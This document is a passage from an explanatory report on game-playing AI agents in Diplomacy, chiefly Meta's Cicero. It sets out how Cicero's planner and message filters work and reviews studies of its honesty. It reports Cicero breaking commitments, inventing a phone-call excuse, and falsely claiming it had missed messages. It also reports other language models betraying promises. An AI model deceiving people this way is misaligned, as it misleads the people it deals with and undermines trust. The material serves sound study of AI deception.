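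A middling score can come from bad tactics or bad cooperation. To learn more about how the agents played, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to review tournament games. Each expert received seven games per agent, one for each power, with the agents' identities hidden. No two experts saw the same games.

All three experts thought DORA played badly. One wrote that it attacked too many players at once without considering that the attacks would turn them against it. Another found that it picked fights it could not win and failed to give potential allies useful support. The third thought some of its support orders were good, but that it misjudged what people were likely to do. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. This expert thought the reason was that DORA did not account for vindictive players, who will retaliate even when another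 move would serve them better.

A likely reason is that DORA plans as if every player were a copy of itself. A copy that has just lost a centre to a neighbour will still cooperate with that neighbour on the next turn if cooperating has the best expected result. The networks also take as input only the current position, the previous one and the latest orders, so an attack several years earlier affects DORA's predictions only through the pieces on the board.

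A person may remember an attack for the rest of the game. Being willing to retaliate can protect a player, because neighbours who expect revenge have a reason not to attack. Taking revenge did not reduce a player's pay in this tournament, since pay did not depend on the score.

The experts also criticised DORA's openings, its defence and blunders it made even when working alone, so its failures were not all social. Playing France in one game, it attacked its only ally, Italy, which was a tactical mistake as well as a betrayal. Better cooperation alone might not have brought it up to Diplodocus's level.

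### BRBot's signals

BRBot often made friendly signals, and one expert thought some of them exceptional. Playing Russia in autumn 1901, for instance, it moved an army back from Warsaw to Moscow, away from Germany and Austria. But it made friendly moves towards every other power, which the expert considered equivalent to signalling nothing. A neighbour can learn something from a support order only if the player would have treated an intended victim differently. BRBot still attacked these neighbours when it had an opportunity, so its signals could even look duplicitous.

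Some of BRBot's signals directly harmed its own position. As Turkey, it supported other powers' moves into Armenia, which borders its home centres. Another expert noticed support orders that seemed to invite a neighbour to take BRBot's centres.

BRBot's practice partners all followed an imitation policy, which may have encouraged this. If people in the recorded games seldom met a player who courted everybody, the policy had few examples of suspicion to learn from. One expert observed that BRBot did best when its neighbours made severe mistakes, as one would expect of an agent trained against a policy that often blunders.

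Two experts called BRBot's cooperation poor, and the third thought excessive signalling undermined it. BRBot still averaged a score of 23%, higher than all but a few of the people. A player could evidently score well in this tournament without being a good ally, so Diplodocus's high scores alone do not show that it cooperated well.

### Disagreement over Diplodocus

The experts gave very different accounts of the two Diplodocus agents.

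| Agent | Judgement of | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Strength | Practical but boring | Strong | Generally strong |
| Diplodocus-High | Cooperation | Low | Very strong in one game, self-defeating in others | Good |
| Diplodocus-Low | Strength | Exceptional | Very weak | Very strong |
| Diplodocus-Low | Cooperation | Pretty good | Poor | Good |

Bakhtin and colleagues note that every expert chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. But Experts 1 and 3 chose Diplodocus-Low on both counts, and Expert 2 chose Diplodocus-High. Expert 1 named Diplodocus-High as the agent they would least like to work with, because it seemed "very much in it for itself". When Diplodocus-High was attacked in a game as France, it fought on but did little to find help.

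Expert 2 instead noticed that in some positions the same agent left a weak ally alone when it could easily have taken the ally's centres. Expert 3 thought the agent signalled much as people do but often chose the wrong partner, repeatedly proposing an alliance to a player who was attacking it.

Diplodocus-Low was Expert 1's favourite for cooperation, but the expert said it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes dropped one before its friendly moves had brought any benefit. This fits the agent's design, since Diplodocus calculates a new policy each turn and nothing commits it to keeping an ally.

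Two experts picked Diplodocus-High as the most human-like agent, and one picked Diplodocus-Low. This is the expected result, since Diplodocus-High had trained with the stronger penalty, but a two-to-one vote is very little evidence.

The experts may disagree because they have different tastes, or because they saw different games. Each expert saw only seven games per agent, so a single disaster made up a seventh of what they saw of that agent. Their judgements of strength were also not fully independent of the scores, because the labels hid each agent's identity but not how it fared, and Expert 1 cited results when assessing both BRBot and Diplodocus-Low. The shared verdict on DORA is more reliable, since three people reached it from 21 different games.

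### The order of the games and the limits of anonymity

The four agents apparently did not take turns throughout the tournament. webDiplomacy's game lists show the bot under one account name in the first round and another in the second, which began in February 2022. A participant in the forum thread *Bot Talk* (2022) recalled that the first account averaged about 27% and considered the second much weaker. Diplodocus therefore probably played in the first round, and DORA and BRBot in the second.

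If so, the people who played DORA and BRBot often had more practice, and the games that the contractor cut short were games with Diplodocus. The Elo calculation gives each person a single rating for the whole tournament, so it cannot correct for people who improved or grew tired. In *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open* (2022), one player blamed a run of bad results on a better bot and perhaps on fatigue from playing too much. Such changes could easily account for the small gap between Diplodocus and BRBot.

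Players also followed the bot from game to game. One kept a public score sheet and noticed a dramatic change in its style after about 50 games, which would fit a switch from one version of Diplodocus to the other. The participant in *Bot Talk* remembered that the second account, as Russia, tended to open with moves to Armenia and Silesia. Those moves threaten both Turkey and Germany, and a regular player could have recognised them on the first turn. Later games with Cicero suggest that such recognition is common. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), people who knew a bot might be present could usually identify it, and returning players did so more accurately.

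Because the tournament was anonymous, a bad reputation did an agent much less harm. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that experienced players normally use what they know of each other's style to decide whom to trust. In the tournament, an agent that had abandoned an ally could start the next game among people who were unsure which player it was. Diplodocus might score lower in a league where everyone remembered its earlier games, or higher if people came to see it as predictable. The players also could not exchange messages, so no agent had to make an explicit promise or decide whether to keep one.

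## How Cicero used human data for its moves and its messages

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, plays Diplomacy and exchanges messages with the other players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main parts, a planner that chooses moves and a language model that turns the plans into messages. Both learned from games on webDiplomacy. The dataset had 125,261 games, 40,408 of which included messages, almost 13 million in all.

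Cicero uses human data in four places. The settings below come from *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

| Task | What Cicero takes from people | Weight on the penalty (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting other players | An imitation policy that reads the messages | 0.001 to 0.3 |
| Choosing its own move | The same imitation policy | 0.003 |
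| Self-play training | An imitation policy that sees the board and past orders but no messages | 0.03 |
| Writing messages | A language model trained to predict what people wrote | No penalty |

The KL penalty therefore governs moves only. Cicero's messages resemble human ones because its language model learned by imitation and never from reward.

### One turn, from the board to a message

In one example from the paper, Cicero plays France and has been fighting England. It proposes a truce, and England agrees to take its fleet out of the English Channel if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic.

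Cicero starts with the anchor policy, an imitation policy that uses the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations to estimate how likely each player is to make each move. Cicero draws 30 moves per player from the anchor and adds up to 30 that rank highly under a policy from self-play. It keeps the 35 that are most likely under the anchor, so it may discard a strong move that people would almost never make before calculating that move's value.

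The anchor policy alone would be easy to fool. In a test position, it gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the policy gave an 85% probability that the army would go to Belgium. Brown and colleagues suggest that people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the policy had learned to treat thanks as a sign of agreement.

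Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL, the planning method used in Diplodocus, which weighs the anchor's probabilities against expected reward. It runs the method separately for each opponent because conversations are private. If Cicero plays Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France cannot react because it does not see the message. For each pairing of Cicero with an opponent, it runs 256 rounds and takes the other five players' moves from the self-play policy, which does not use messages as input.

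The range of λ values covers players who do what their conversations suggest and players who mostly pursue their own advantage. Cicero accounts for possible lies without a separate lie detector. A promise raises the probability of the promised move under the anchor, but the planner lowers that probability if the player would gain by breaking the promise.

In the truce example, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England would withdraw to the North Sea, and it moved its own fleet back as agreed. When the researchers substituted a hostile reply, Cicero predicted an English attack with about 90% probability and attacked Edinburgh. In a third version, England asked Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland as well. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies in place because moving them out would have made it too vulnerable.

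Predicting each of the other six players' moves separately misses how those players have coordinated with each other. Suppose Germany is equally likely to support a French move to the Ruhr or to Munich, and France is equally likely to make either move. If Cicero treated the two choices as independent, they would mismatch half the time, even though the two players have probably agreed on one plan by message. Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of moves from its predictions and gives more weight to those whose moves are likely to occur together under the self-play policy. If mismatches occur only 10% of the time under that policy, the weighting cuts them from 50% to about 10%.

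Cicero then chooses its own move and prepares an intent for each message. An intent is a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. Cicero's part is the move it currently plans to make. For the recipient's part, Cicero looks for moves that the recipient seems reasonably likely to make and that people would plausibly discuss at that point, then picks the one that is best for Cicero.

The language model writes candidate messages from the intent, and several filters remove bad ones before Cicero sends anything. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it recalculates its plans. At the end of the turn, it plays the move it calculated most recently.

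### The price of an unusual move

Cicero chooses the move $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected score of the move against the other players' predicted policies, $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i(a_i)$ is the anchor's probability for the move. This is the piKL objective for a player who must settle on a single move, since the KL divergence is then $-\ln \tau_i(a_i)$.

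Suppose people choose one move 100 times less often than another. The penalty for choosing the rarer move is larger by

$$0.003 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.014$$

According to the supplement, the highest possible score is 1, so the unusual move needs to raise Cicero's expected score by only 1.4 percentage points, about a tenth of an average player's score.

A single supply centre can be worth much more than the penalty. In the four-way draw from the first section, the player with 8 centres scored 19.8%. Taking one centre from the player with 10 would have raised that score to 25.2%, a gain of 5.4 percentage points, which is nearly four times the penalty.

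Cicero still stayed closer to human play than Diplodocus, which normally chose its moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$. At that value, the penalty for the same unusual move would have been less than 0.0005. Brown and colleagues multiplied Cicero's λ values by ten on the first turn to vary its openings, as in Diplodocus.

Because the anchor takes Cicero's conversations as input, the penalty also slightly favors moves that match what Cicero has said it will do. After Cicero agrees to support Austria, for example, the anchor will usually give a higher probability to moves that include the support. Brown and colleagues report that this made Cicero favor moves consistent with its messages when several moves had similar values.

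### Why every player shares one anchor in self-play

The values in this rule come from a network that Cicero's designers trained by self-play. The copies played each other without messages, because simulating conversations in millions of positions would have taken too much computation. But Cicero needed values for positions in games where players can talk and coordinate.

The human games contain much of this information, since people who had agreed on a plan often made moves that fit together. A policy that predicts each player separately loses this information. In the X and Y game, suppose two allies always talk first, and choose X together half the time and Y together half the time. Separate anchors would give each ally a 50% chance of choosing X, so independent draws would match only half the time. A single anchor for the pair would give a 50% chance to both choosing X, 50% to both choosing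 Y and 0% to a mismatch.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used one anchor for the joint moves of all seven players. Their ideal version of each planning step moves towards

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\left\{\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i Q_i(a_i)\right\}$$

where $a$ is now a whole set of moves, one for each player, and $Q_i(a_i)$ is the average value to player $i$ of its own part. With 35 moves per player there are more than 60 billion sets, so the program works from a sample. As in Diplodocus, the anchor stays fixed throughout training.

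Brown and colleagues compared this training with the version used for Diplodocus, which treats players as independent. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, an agent with the new value network scored 55%, compared with 47% for the older method. In a population of bots that did not coordinate, the new network scored 22% and the older method 26%. The shared anchor helps only if the other players coordinate, as people who exchange messages usually can.

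### A language model trained by imitation

Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters. Its designers started with a model trained on internet text, then trained it to predict the messages in the human games. It receives the conversation, the board, recent orders, the player's rating and the intent behind the message. During play, the designers always set the rating to the top fifth so that the model would write like a stronger player.

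Cicero's developers never rewarded the model for the points its messages earned. Copies of Cicero also exchanged no messages in self-play, so they could not develop a private code like the one that Lewis and colleagues' negotiation agents began to form in 2017.

Reward still influences Cicero's messages through the planner, which chooses the intents, and through one of the filters. For each of eight candidate messages, this filter predicts how the recipient would respond and calculates the expected score of Cicero's planned move. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of 1.1, the filter discards the three lowest-scoring messages. Cicero then chooses at random from the rest. Brown and colleagues set these thresholds so that the filter would discard messages about 15% of the time.

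The 2017 negotiators with rollouts also chose among messages by their predicted results, but they always sent the highest-scoring one. Brown and colleagues avoided this because they wanted to block the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. In a test, Diplomacy experts who had a preference favored the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time.

Cicero's designers trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from corrupted ones, such as messages that named the wrong country or province. These classifiers rejected 53% of what the language model wrote in the league games. Other filters blocked insults and repetition. The designers also banned about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", because people often discussed such things but Cicero had no information about them.

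Two experts from the research team rated unfiltered messages in 126 positions. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan and 87% consistent with the board. For a model given the board but not the plan, 83% were consistent with the plan. Jonathan Gratch, a researcher quoted in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, took the error rate of about 10% to mean that Cicero was "saying a lot of crap". The filters would have removed some of these errors, and the experts had picked the positions because they were interesting, so the rate in ordinary play may have differed.

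### Training messages to match plans

The language model needed examples of both plans and messages to learn how they relate. The recorded games contain the messages and the final orders, but not what players planned when they wrote the messages. If a player offered to support a neighbour and then attacked, using the final orders as the plan would have paired the offer of support with a plan to attack. The model could then have learned to write friendly offers whenever Cicero planned an attack.

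The designers instead trained a second model to infer a plan from the conversation. To remove the turns that looked most like lies from its training games, they calculated how likely a player was to receive a message such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

The designers did not give this model anything the players wrote after the message it was labelling, since a later message might have changed the plan. They also added an invented exchange in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. This made the model predict what the players would do if they went along with the message. In a test on 194 messages labelled by hand, its predictions contained the orders mentioned 97% of the time, up from 77% for a basic version. Removing the suspected lies accounted for the last four percentage points.

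The language model therefore learned to write messages that match the plan it receives. In a public question session, the research team, posting as MetaAI_Official, explained that during a game Cicero always gives the model the move it actually plans to make. The team added that Cicero might withhold details from a player it planned to attack.

Andrew Goff, the champion who had reviewed SearchBot's games, also worked on Cicero. He told Vice, in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that Cicero performed better when it did not lie, even if it announced its attacks. He compared this with what the best human players learn about lying. But Cicero's designers built in its honesty through the training labels and the choice of intents. Cicero did not learn it by trying both approaches in self-play, where it sent no messages.

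*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes another team member, Adam Lerer, who gave a more practical reason. He said the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would damage later cooperation. The published simulations do not include a version designed to lie, so they cannot show how much honesty helped.

### How a sincere promise can fail

Cicero's messages have to match its plan only at the time it writes them. Suppose Cicero tells England that it will withdraw its fleet, and Germany then offers to support an attack on Edinburgh. Cicero recalculates and may find that attacking is now worth more than withdrawing. Its design doesn't require it to keep the earlier promise or to warn England that the plan has changed.

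The small penalty on unusual moves makes Cicero somewhat less likely to break the promise, but the value network does not. That network takes as input the board and recent orders, not the messages, so it gives a position the same value whether Cicero kept or broke its word to reach it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over a whole game.

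The penalty's protection can expire because Cicero's models read only a limited amount of text, typically the messages from the last few turns. Once an old promise drops out of that text, the anchor no longer takes it into account.

To save time, Cicero plans only the current turn and uses an imitation model to fill in the later part of an intent. Its promises about the following turn are therefore based on less planning from the start. If it promises to help Italy next turn, the message reflects what people in that situation tended to intend, and Cicero has not calculated whether helping would be a good move.

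Some messages were out of date before Cicero sent them. In the league, a separate machine handled each conversation, and only messages from that conversation's partner could interrupt it. Cicero could therefore send England a message based on a plan that Germany's latest message had already changed. The designers accepted this because constant interruptions would have kept Cicero from replying at all in five-minute turns.

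The language model can also write messages that don't follow its intent. To catch these, another filter checks whether a message makes Cicero's planned move seem less likely. Brown and colleagues tested this filter on 1,013 messages, only 20 of which contradicted the plan. It caught 13 of the 20 (65%) but also removed about a quarter of the acceptable messages.

The value filter can penalise messages that reveal Cicero's plans. If a message reveals a planned attack on Edinburgh, England will probably defend Edinburgh, which makes the attack less valuable, so the filter may discard the message. A vague or friendly message that leaves Edinburgh undefended will score better. The filter does not check whether a message is true, so it could also favour a false one that the other safeguards missed.

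Mike Lewis, who had led the Deal or No Deal work and also worked on Cicero, said that Cicero was designed never to backstab intentionally but sometimes "changes its mind". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern's reply that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". *We need to talk about Cicero* makes the related objection that people expect an intention to last, so a promise that an agent may drop seconds later hardly counts as one. Lewis's description fits how Cicero writes each message, but a player who relies on its promises also needs Cicero to keep to its plan until the end of the turn.

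### The 2022 league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Negotiations lasted five minutes per turn, and games ended after 1908 in the game's calendar. The researchers originally wanted to test Cicero with a day for each turn, but one game in that format can take months.

The website told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players which games included an AI. Usernames were hidden during play. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and expected players to treat a known bot differently. In their earlier games without messages, some people had tried to identify the bot in order to attack it. The team revealed Cicero's identity after the study and asked players for permission to publish their conversations.

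No player showed suspicion of an AI in messages during the games, though one voiced suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues think time pressure helped Cicero go undetected, since players had little time to question odd messages and people in a hurry make similar mistakes.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%. Cicero's average was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, placing fourth out of 46 in the supplement's list of scores. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second to a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

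These scores do not show how much the messages contributed. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% against people without sending any messages, though in a different format and against different players. The team did not test a silent Cicero with people because it expected them to find the agent frustrating and recognise it as an AI.

Simulations could not settle the matter either. Against six imitation agents, Cicero's average score was 32.0%, and it rose to 50.4% when the researchers made Cicero send about four times as many messages. Removing the intents and all the filters did not lower its scores. The imitation agents had learned from human games that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%.

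Brown and colleagues found better evidence in the orders from the league games. They counted the supports, to or from Cicero, that matched a move the other player actually made. There were 2.6 per game with Cicero's final orders, 2.1 with the orders it would have given before any messages that turn, and 1.6 with Diplodocus-High's orders. Talking therefore improved Cicero's coordination with people, but the human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

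## Whether Cicero kept its word and cooperated

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in their paper on Cicero that they had made its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Two other groups have tested this claim. One searched the logs of Cicero's games for lies and broken promises. The other ran 24 new games with people and counted how often Cicero and its opponents failed to do what they had said they would.

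### Promises and excuses in the game logs

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. An AI system can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to help England if another power attacked there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany to move in, adding that England thought it had French support.

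Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise after planning the attack. The order of the messages rules out a single change of plan, but Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so it could have switched from Germany's side to England's and back. *We need to talk about Cicero* calls this reading absurd. The essay points out that people who change their minds in good faith behave differently from liars. Someone who agrees to share a flat and then gets a job in another town will normally tell the other person straight away. Cicero didn't tell England, and it told Germany that England was mistaken.

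The promise may also have been a language error. Cicero's language model wrote from an intent, which listed planned orders and had no place for a condition such as "if anyone invades". The model would have had to add the condition itself, and a filter that compared messages with planned orders would have had little to check. Park and colleagues quote the messages but not Cicero's plans at the time, so their evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Their claim that Cicero planned the whole deception in advance is harder to believe, because its planner chose orders and could not plan a series of messages to different players.

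In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area both would keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. This looks more like a change of plan, since the agreement came first. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say that deception helped it win, though one game cannot show how it would have done without the deception.

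In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Cicero could have planned the attack when it made the agreement or decided on it later. Its reply is poor evidence of why it attacked, because the language model received only the planned orders, without the planner's reasons for them, and wrote the kind of justification that people give after an attack. The explanation may still have been accurate by luck, since Cicero predicts other players' moves and could have predicted a Russian attack.

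On another occasion, a fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero's plans contained only orders for the game, so they cannot have called for this claim. Its language model had learned from people's messages and produced an excuse a person might give. The excuse was false, and Park and colleagues suggest it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

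### Silence before an attack

In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, says that it generally did not lie about its plans but stopped writing to players it was about to attack or annoy. He says the language model would produce honest messages, and the filter that estimates a message's effect on Cicero's score would reject them all. In the published settings, that filter discards only three of eight candidates at a time, so either other filters removed the rest or his account is simplified.

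On the next turn, Cicero would quite often apologise, saying it had not seen the other player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes the language model picked up this excuse from people, who often use it after a silence. The excuse was untrue when Cicero had received the message, because its planner had already taken the message into account. Players often accepted the excuse as an honest mistake and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same person.

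If Zijlstra's recollection is right, this habit is stronger evidence for the charge of systematic deception than the North Sea case, because it happened often and gave Cicero an advantage. But Zijlstra does not say how many times it happened.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, also trace Cicero's deception to this filter, although its developers had aimed for honesty. They count it as deception, too, that the developers chose to have Cicero pass as a human player for the study. They place the Cicero research at the second of four risk levels, partly because the harm was lost games and misplaced trust among people playing for fun.

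Meta responded to the criticism in a Guardian article that FinTech Weekly reproduced. A spokesperson called Cicero "purely a research project" and said that Meta's researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy and that the company had no plans to use the research. In these remarks, the spokesperson addressed the danger outside the game but neither accepted nor disputed the examples from the logs.

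Diplomacy players can mislead each other without sending messages. Zijlstra played Austria in a no-press game against Diplodocus, which was playing Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early on, but then repeatedly supported Austrian units when this had no tactical use. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate. When Zijlstra accepted and left an opening, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

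### Twenty-four games with people who expected a bot

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tried to measure how often Cicero broke its word and whether it did so more than people, which examples from logs cannot show. The study used 24 games, which took more than 200 hours of human playing time. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least \$70 a game, and told them beforehand that they would face a computer.

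People marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. Before each round of negotiation, they entered the moves they planned to make. Cicero's intents gave the same information about its own moves.

The researchers had already trained a parser on messages from earlier games between people to turn text into structured statements about moves, such as "Germany moves its fleet to Sweden". The parser let them compare what players said with what they did. If Germany agreed to move to Sweden but attacked Norway, that counted as a broken commitment. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden because England suggested it, that counted as successful persuasion. The table gives the results for each pairing.

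| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Per message, people broke commitments to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke commitments to people. But Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages, about 205 per seat compared with 107 for people. The parser found 130 broken commitments by Cicero and 98 by people, or 1.3 per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person, so by that measure they were almost equally reliable. The share of promises that each side broke would be a better measure, but the study divides broken commitments by all messages, including those that promised nothing.

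The parser also made many mistakes. In a check of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39 as broken commitments. Experts agreed with 20 and found 8 more it had missed. In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat if an enemy forced it out of Serbia, and the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. If the parser misread people's messages more often than Cicero's, that could explain some of the difference in the table.

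### Lies and suspicion

People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to other people. The study gives these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, but people wrote to Cicero much more often than to each other. Lies made up about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and about 2.0% of their messages to other people. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero at a higher rate because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

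Cicero could not mark its own lies, so the finding that it was less deceptive than people is based only on broken commitments. These include promises that a player meant when making them but later dropped, which people also did. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages from people and judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had not marked 13 of the 16 as lies. One person playing France agreed to keep out of Burgundy, marked the message as true, and then moved there. Mike Lewis's remark that Cicero sometimes "changes its mind" would also apply to some human players.

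People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of each other's. These suspicions are poor evidence that Cicero lied, because players recognised only 5 of the 45 lies that people told each other. But even unjustified suspicion can prevent cooperation, since a player who doubts an offer of support is unlikely to rely on it.

### How well Cicero worked with people

People and Cicero each tried to persuade others in roughly 8% of their messages. Among human recipients, another person's suggestion succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. Cicero was also hard to persuade. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and hardly reacts to what other players say. The study calls Cicero's communication transactional because Cicero relied more on strong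 moves than on building alliances.

Persuasion is only part of cooperation, since two players who already plan the same attack can use messages to confirm it without either persuading the other. A survey after the games asked about cooperation more broadly, though it had only 42 responses to these questions. In the survey, 29% agreed that they could make plans with the AI players and 52% disagreed. For plans with other players in general, 33% agreed and 31% disagreed. The survey also found that 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, while 17% said the same of the AI players.

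Some of this distrust may have come from knowing that bots were present. The study reports that people could reliably identify Cicero, with an F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. An F-score combines the share of bots that a player spots with the share of the player's accusations that are correct. Bots made up about four of each person's six opponents, so someone who called every opponent a bot would have found all four and been right two-thirds of the time, for a score of 0.8. The final score is therefore weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. Returning players did score higher than newcomers, which suggests that people learned to notice something about Cicero's play or writing.

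Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They filled 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. For each of the seven powers, they also finished with more supply centres on average than people did. Their lead was only 0.2 centres as Italy but 6.9 as Austria, and some of these averages come from very few people. The human players also faced several copies at once, which may have understood each other's moves better than people could.

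### How much messages helped Cicero win

To find out what Cicero gained from communication, the researchers also ran 180 games with copies of Cicero in all seven seats. In each game, three copies could send messages and four stayed silent. In 60 games, the three wrote freely. In another 60, only messages that the parser recognised as about game actions got through. In the last 60, the program replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

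The researchers then estimated how a player's final number of supply centres depended on its power and the type of messages it sent. Playing France instead of Russia, an average power, added 2.8 centres (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). Messages limited to game actions were the best type, but they had no clear advantage over random messages, adding 0.2 centres (interval −0.5 to 0.9).

This result suggests that Cicero can play strongly without meaningful conversation, but it does not show how much of its success came from cooperation. The experiment changed what the players said, but silent copies could still cooperate by supporting each other's units.

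Conversation is also less useful in games among copies of Cicero than in games with people. The copies use the same networks to predict one another, so they may coordinate without talking, as two copies of the Y-agent would in the X and Y game. Cicero and a person have no shared policy. Cicero also adopted few of its copies' suggestions, so even a persuasive message was unlikely to change the game.

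The scoring could also miss some benefits of messaging. If a message helps one talking player take a centre from another, the average for the three talking players stays the same. It would rise only if they gained centres from the four silent players.

In the 2022 league, messages improved Cicero's coordination with people, since more of its support orders matched their moves after negotiation than before. The 24-game study proposed a more direct test, having people play against a version of Cicero that could send only messages about moves. If it won as often as the full version, the rest of Cicero's conversation would seem to contribute little.

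These doubts also weaken the argument in *We need to talk about Cicero* that, because Cicero won so often, its mixture of honesty and deception must have been close to the best possible. An agent can win through good moves even if its messages are far from ideal.

### Why both studies can be right

Park and colleagues looked for examples of deception, which can prove that it happened but not how often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* measured a rate, but its method would have missed most of their examples because its parser compares promised moves with actual orders. The parser cannot check an invented girlfriend or an apology for an unread message, and it cannot detect a broken alliance or non-aggression agreement. It would probably also have missed the conditional promise to England. Of the cases from the logs, the demilitarised zone comes closest to what it can detect.

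The parser missed the same kinds of deception by people. In one game, a person playing Italy accepted an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and then deceived it in a way the parser didn't detect. The number of messages people marked as their own lies was more than three times the number the parser flagged for broken commitments. Deception was therefore probably more common than the table shows, at least among people. Nobody has measured Cicero's rate by a broader definition.

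The low rate of broken commitments supports a narrow version of the developers' claim, that Cicero usually made the moves it had told others it would make. The rate is not evidence that Cicero was honest about its reasons, its absences or whether it had read a message.

### Promises by language models without a human anchor

Cicero's planner started from a model of human Diplomacy play. Newer general-purpose language models can play the full game without one and without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board to a model in text, lists its legal moves and passes its messages to other players. They tested each model by having it play France against six copies of a smaller language model.

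They examined promises from four of these models, in eight games each. One GPT-4o judge picked out promises from the messages and sorted them into types, and another checked them against the orders that followed. On average, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The table shows what share of each type of promise the models broke.

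| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues call these broken promises betrayals and suggest that the models kept promises that required little sacrifice and broke those that restricted them most. Incompetence could produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must write a valid order that matches another player's move. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and the researchers note that support orders were often invalid. Their method also counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

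These percentages are not directly comparable to Cicero's 0.76%, because that figure is a share of all its messages to people. The judging is also uncertain. Three GPT-4o judges with different settings agreed 84% of the time in a check on 50 messages, but judges based on the same model can make the same errors. The opponents were all language models, so the results do not show how often these models would break promises to people.

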